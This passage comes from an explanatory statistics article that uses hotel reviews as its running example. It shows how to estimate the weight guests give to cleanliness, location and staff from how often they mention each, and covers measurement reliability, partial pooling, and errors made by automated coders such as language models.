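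The chain can measure deviation by comparing expected cleanliness, based on the score guests saw when they booked, with actual cleanliness, based on an inspection or other guests' ratings from the same week. Asking guests about cleanliness just before they write their reviews would prompt them to mention it. The chain should also treat pleasant and unpleasant surprises separately, as with counts of praise and complaints.

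To estimate ease, the chain can ask a separate sample of guests how clear an idea they have of whether a room is good or bad in each respect, as Hsee did with CD players. The questions should cover both ordinary and extreme cases, because ease may change with deviation.

### Why slopes are safer than counts

The guest in the mention model gave cleanliness the most weight but mentioned it least, because the room was nearly as expected. Suppose the same guest has a series of stays in which every deviation is higher by 1, with the scale extended past 1 to allow for extreme surprises.

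| Dimension | True weight | Chance of a mention before | Chance of a mention after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Rise | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.5 | 35% | 80% | −0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Location | 0.3 | 55% | 80% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Staff | 0.2 | 45% | 65% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last column matches the true weights, and the calculation doesn't use ease or the threshold:

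weight = rise in the dimension's log-odds / total rise for all dimensions

Ease and the threshold are the same before and after, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts one set of log-odds from the other. This leaves *a* × weight, and dividing by the total removes *a*. A more talkative guest would mention everything more often, but the rises in log-odds would be the same.

Counting mentions gives a different estimate for each set of hotels. Cleanliness gets 26% of mentions before the change and 36% afterwards, when it ties with location, but neither figure is close to the true weight of cleanliness.

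The method works only if ease stays the same as deviation grows. It may not, since guests may hardly notice that a walk to the station is slightly longer than expected, while anyone can tell that an hour's walk is bad. Suppose location's ease rises from 0.6 to 1.6 along with the deviation, and nothing else changes. The guest then mentions location 92% of the time, and the log-odds of a mention rise by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The estimated weights become 0.44 for location, 0.40 for cleanliness and 0.16 for staff, so location wrongly comes first.

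The number *a* must also be the same for every dimension. If people enjoy telling stories about other people, a surprise involving staff may be twice as likely to prompt a comment as an equally important surprise about the room. With *a* at 8 for staff and 4 for the rest, the estimated weight for staff would be 0.33, above location at 0.25. The analyst can't detect this from mentions alone, because a larger *a* and a larger weight have the same effect on them, and so has to compare the estimated weights with people's choices.

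Unmeasured influences can also distort slopes. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, showed that groups can seem to have different slopes in models of this kind when they differ only in their amount of unexplained variation. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, adds that this can happen even when the omitted influences are unrelated to the ones in the model. If unmeasured differences between stays typically shifted the log-odds of mentioning cleanliness by 2 in either direction, the estimated slope for cleanliness would be about 1.3 instead of 2.0, and its weight would be 0.39. Comparing raw slopes between, say, business travellers and families can therefore be misleading. Comparing each group's shares is safer, provided that the unexplained variation affects all the dimensions about equally.

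### How noise hides a relationship

A researcher might check weights inferred from comments by correlating them with the same guests' stated weights. A low correlation may mean comments don't reveal weights, or that one of the measures is noisy.

Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, defines the usual measure of *reliability* as:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

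A reliability of 0.5 means that half the variation in guests' estimated weights reflects real differences between them. Noise shrinks a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If the true correlation between mention-based and stated weights is 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, the researcher will see a correlation of about 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.35. Noise accounts for the whole drop from 0.6, though the result looks like weak agreement.

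Dividing 0.35 by √0.35 recovers the 0.6. This correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, is risky when a reliability is low. If the researcher's sample happened to give a reliability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 1.3, which is impossible. Li and Ni (2026) encountered this problem in *Measured or Real?* with two measures of how hard images are for a computer to classify. The corrected correlations exceeded 1 in size for 70 of 100 types of image.

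Li and Ni prove that estimating the reliabilities from separate data doesn't solve the problem. They recommend correcting only when both are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) gives a cautious way to calculate the uncertainty of a corrected correlation in small samples. Researchers should also report the uncorrected correlation.

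The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. A guest who has just dealt with a blocked sink may complain about the bathroom and then rate bathrooms as very important, but do neither a month later. The correlation would then be too high even before the correction, which would raise it further. Collecting the comments and the stated weights on different occasions avoids this.

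More data per person is a better remedy than a correction. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability from K times as much data:

new reliability = K × old reliability / (1 + (K − 1) × old reliability)

Doubling the data raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.67, but much more data is needed when reliability starts near zero. With the split-half correlations of 0.02 to 0.044 that Chen and colleagues observed or simulated for PRISM, each person would need roughly 150 to 300 conversations to reach a reliability of 0.7.

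Noise in the measured deviations does a different kind of damage, because it flattens slopes. Deviation is the difference between two measurements, and *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* notes a long history of concern about the reliability of such differences when the two measurements are highly correlated. If they vary equally:

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

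Suppose expected and actual cleanliness each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, since hotels that look clean online usually are. Their difference has a reliability of only 0.5, which would roughly halve the slope for cleanliness. If the chain measured the other deviations perfectly, the weight of cleanliness would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33, below location at 0.40.

### Combining data from many guests

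Estimating slopes takes many reviews, and most TripAdvisor reviewers have written only one. If one guest wrote 20 reviews, half at each level of deviation in the table, the margin of error for the cleanliness slope would be about ±2, as large as the slope itself. With 2,000 reviews from many guests, the margin would be about ±0.2.

A group's average weight can be accurate even when the estimates for its members are nearly useless. Suppose guests' true weights for cleanliness average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each guest's estimate has a standard error of 0.4. The reliability of the individual estimates is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.06. The margin of error is about ±0.8 for one guest's estimate but about ±0.03 for the average over 1,000 guests.

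Krajcsi gives a well-known example from psychology. People take longer to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. Researchers find this effect easily even in small groups, but individual scores often differ considerably from one test to the next. If people are very similar, small errors are enough to change their ranking. Low reliability can therefore mean that guests have nearly the same weights.

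*Partial pooling* is a compromise between giving everyone the group average and estimating each person separately. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, give a formula that amounts to:

pooled estimate = reliability × person's own estimate + (1 − reliability) × group average

If a guest's own reviews suggest a weight of 0.9 for cleanliness, the pooled estimate is 0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.5, or about 0.52. With ten times as many reviews, the reliability would rise from 0.06 to 0.38, so the guest's own reviews would count for more and the pooled estimate would be 0.65.

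Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, in eight schools. The raw estimates ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, with standard errors of 9 to 18. Partial pooling narrowed the range to gains of 5 to 11 points. In simulations based on these schools, where the true differences between schools were small, 7% of ordinary comparisons between two schools were statistically significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With partial pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. An analyst who ranks guests by their raw estimates would make similar mistakes.

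For the chain's reviews, a suitable model is:

log-odds that a guest mentions a dimension = guest's talkativeness + dimension's ease + effect of any prompt + guest's slope × deviation

Each guest's slope for a dimension comes from a bell curve around the group's slope. The data determine the centre and width of the curve at the same time as the individual slopes.

Market researchers have long done something similar with conjoint surveys. *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* used simulated data to compare a model with a continuous spread of weights and one that sorts people into a few groups. The two models were equally good at recovering individual weights and predicting ratings of new products. Separate models for each person overfitted the data, meaning that they fitted noise as if it reflected preferences.

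Pooling can also hide what unusual people value. A wheelchair user who has written one review will get a near-average weight for step-free access, which is probably far too low. If the chain knows about the wheelchair, it can pool that guest with other wheelchair users.

*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) gives a rule of thumb for choosing what to report, based on the average weight the pooled estimates give to the group. If this weight is near 0, the analyst can use the individual estimates without pooling, and if it is near 1, the analyst might as well report only the group figure. For the guests in the example, the average weight is 0.94. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that unreliable measures also make groups look more alike when the analyst expresses the difference between them relative to the spread between people.

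### Checks a reader should demand

A reader should ask how often the program or person coding the comments was wrong. Analysts usually check this by reading some of the comments the program flagged, which reveals false alarms but not missed mentions. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how missed cases can distort an estimate. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. It rarely called an on-site job remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid more than similar remote jobs it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small.

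Missed mentions distort slopes less if they are random. If the chain's program missed half of all mentions at random, the estimated weight of cleanliness would be 0.52 instead of 0.5. But dissatisfied customers tend to describe problems in their own words, so a program may miss more mentions when the deviation is large. Suppose the chain's program catches 90% of mentions of cleanliness before the change in the table and 60% afterwards, and catches every mention of location and staff. The estimated weight of cleanliness would then fall to 0.25, the lowest of the three.

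High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a simulation in which the true effect was 1.0. Labels from a coder with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels from two coders with about 94% accuracy, whose errors depended on which group a case belonged to, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies that used automated coding. Most reported the coding's accuracy, but only one corrected its results for the errors. The paper recommends coding a sample by hand and using it to adjust the estimates. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says that hand-coding 5–10% of the texts is typically enough.

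That may not be enough when missed mentions are rare and scattered among thousands of other comments. In the PRISM study by Chen and colleagues, an independent coder read 222 comments, but the share of requests for shorter answers that the rules had caught could still have been anywhere from 12% to 56%. Farahat recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged texts within each subgroup and hiding the outcome from the coders. For reviews, that means hiding the star rating and how clean the room was.

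A second check is to randomly vary how easy an attribute is to judge, for example by telling half the guests the usual range of hygiene scores. In the hotel example, if this raised the ease of judging cleanliness by 0.8, mentions of cleanliness would go from 35% to 55% before the change in deviation, and from 80% to 90% after it. The slope would still be 2.0. If the estimated weights change as much as the counts do, the method is partly measuring ease.

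The slope itself may get steeper, as it did for the exam scores in Hsee and colleagues' experiment. Ease then multiplies the effect of deviation instead of adding to it, so the model needs to change. The slope among guests who know the range is probably the better guide to how much they care.

Review sites can run such experiments. Qahri-Saremi, Kordzadeh and Turel (2026), in *Review First or Rate First*, randomised whether 1,101 people rated or wrote first. Yotpo's prompts are partly random, so they could also serve as an experiment if the company recorded each topic's chance of appearing.

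The weights should also predict choices that the analyst held back, especially those for which different weights give different predictions. Suppose Hotel D scores 9 for cleanliness and 5 for both location and staff, while Hotel E scores 5 for cleanliness, 8 for location and 7 for staff. D scores higher under the true weights in the example, by 7.0 to 6.3, but E scores higher under weights based on shares of mentions, by 6.9 to 6.0. If D were better on everything, both sets of weights would predict D, and a correct prediction wouldn't help the analyst tell which set was right.

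Weights estimated from a person's comments have to predict better than the group's weights to show that the comments add anything. In PRISM, using a person's other comments produced a tiny gain. Of 12 comparisons, this was the only one whose confidence interval was entirely above zero, and Chen and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

The choice of test also affects whether weights appear useful. When Chen and colleagues estimated separate weights for each person, their predictions of the size of ratings improved slightly, but their predictions of which answer the person would prefer did not. A company picking the best answer for each user would gain nothing detectable from those weights.

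Finally, the analyst can shuffle the weights among people and check whether another person's weights do as well. Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned people's stated priorities 1,000 times. The real priorities did not clearly match the weights on the text features better than the shuffled ones did.
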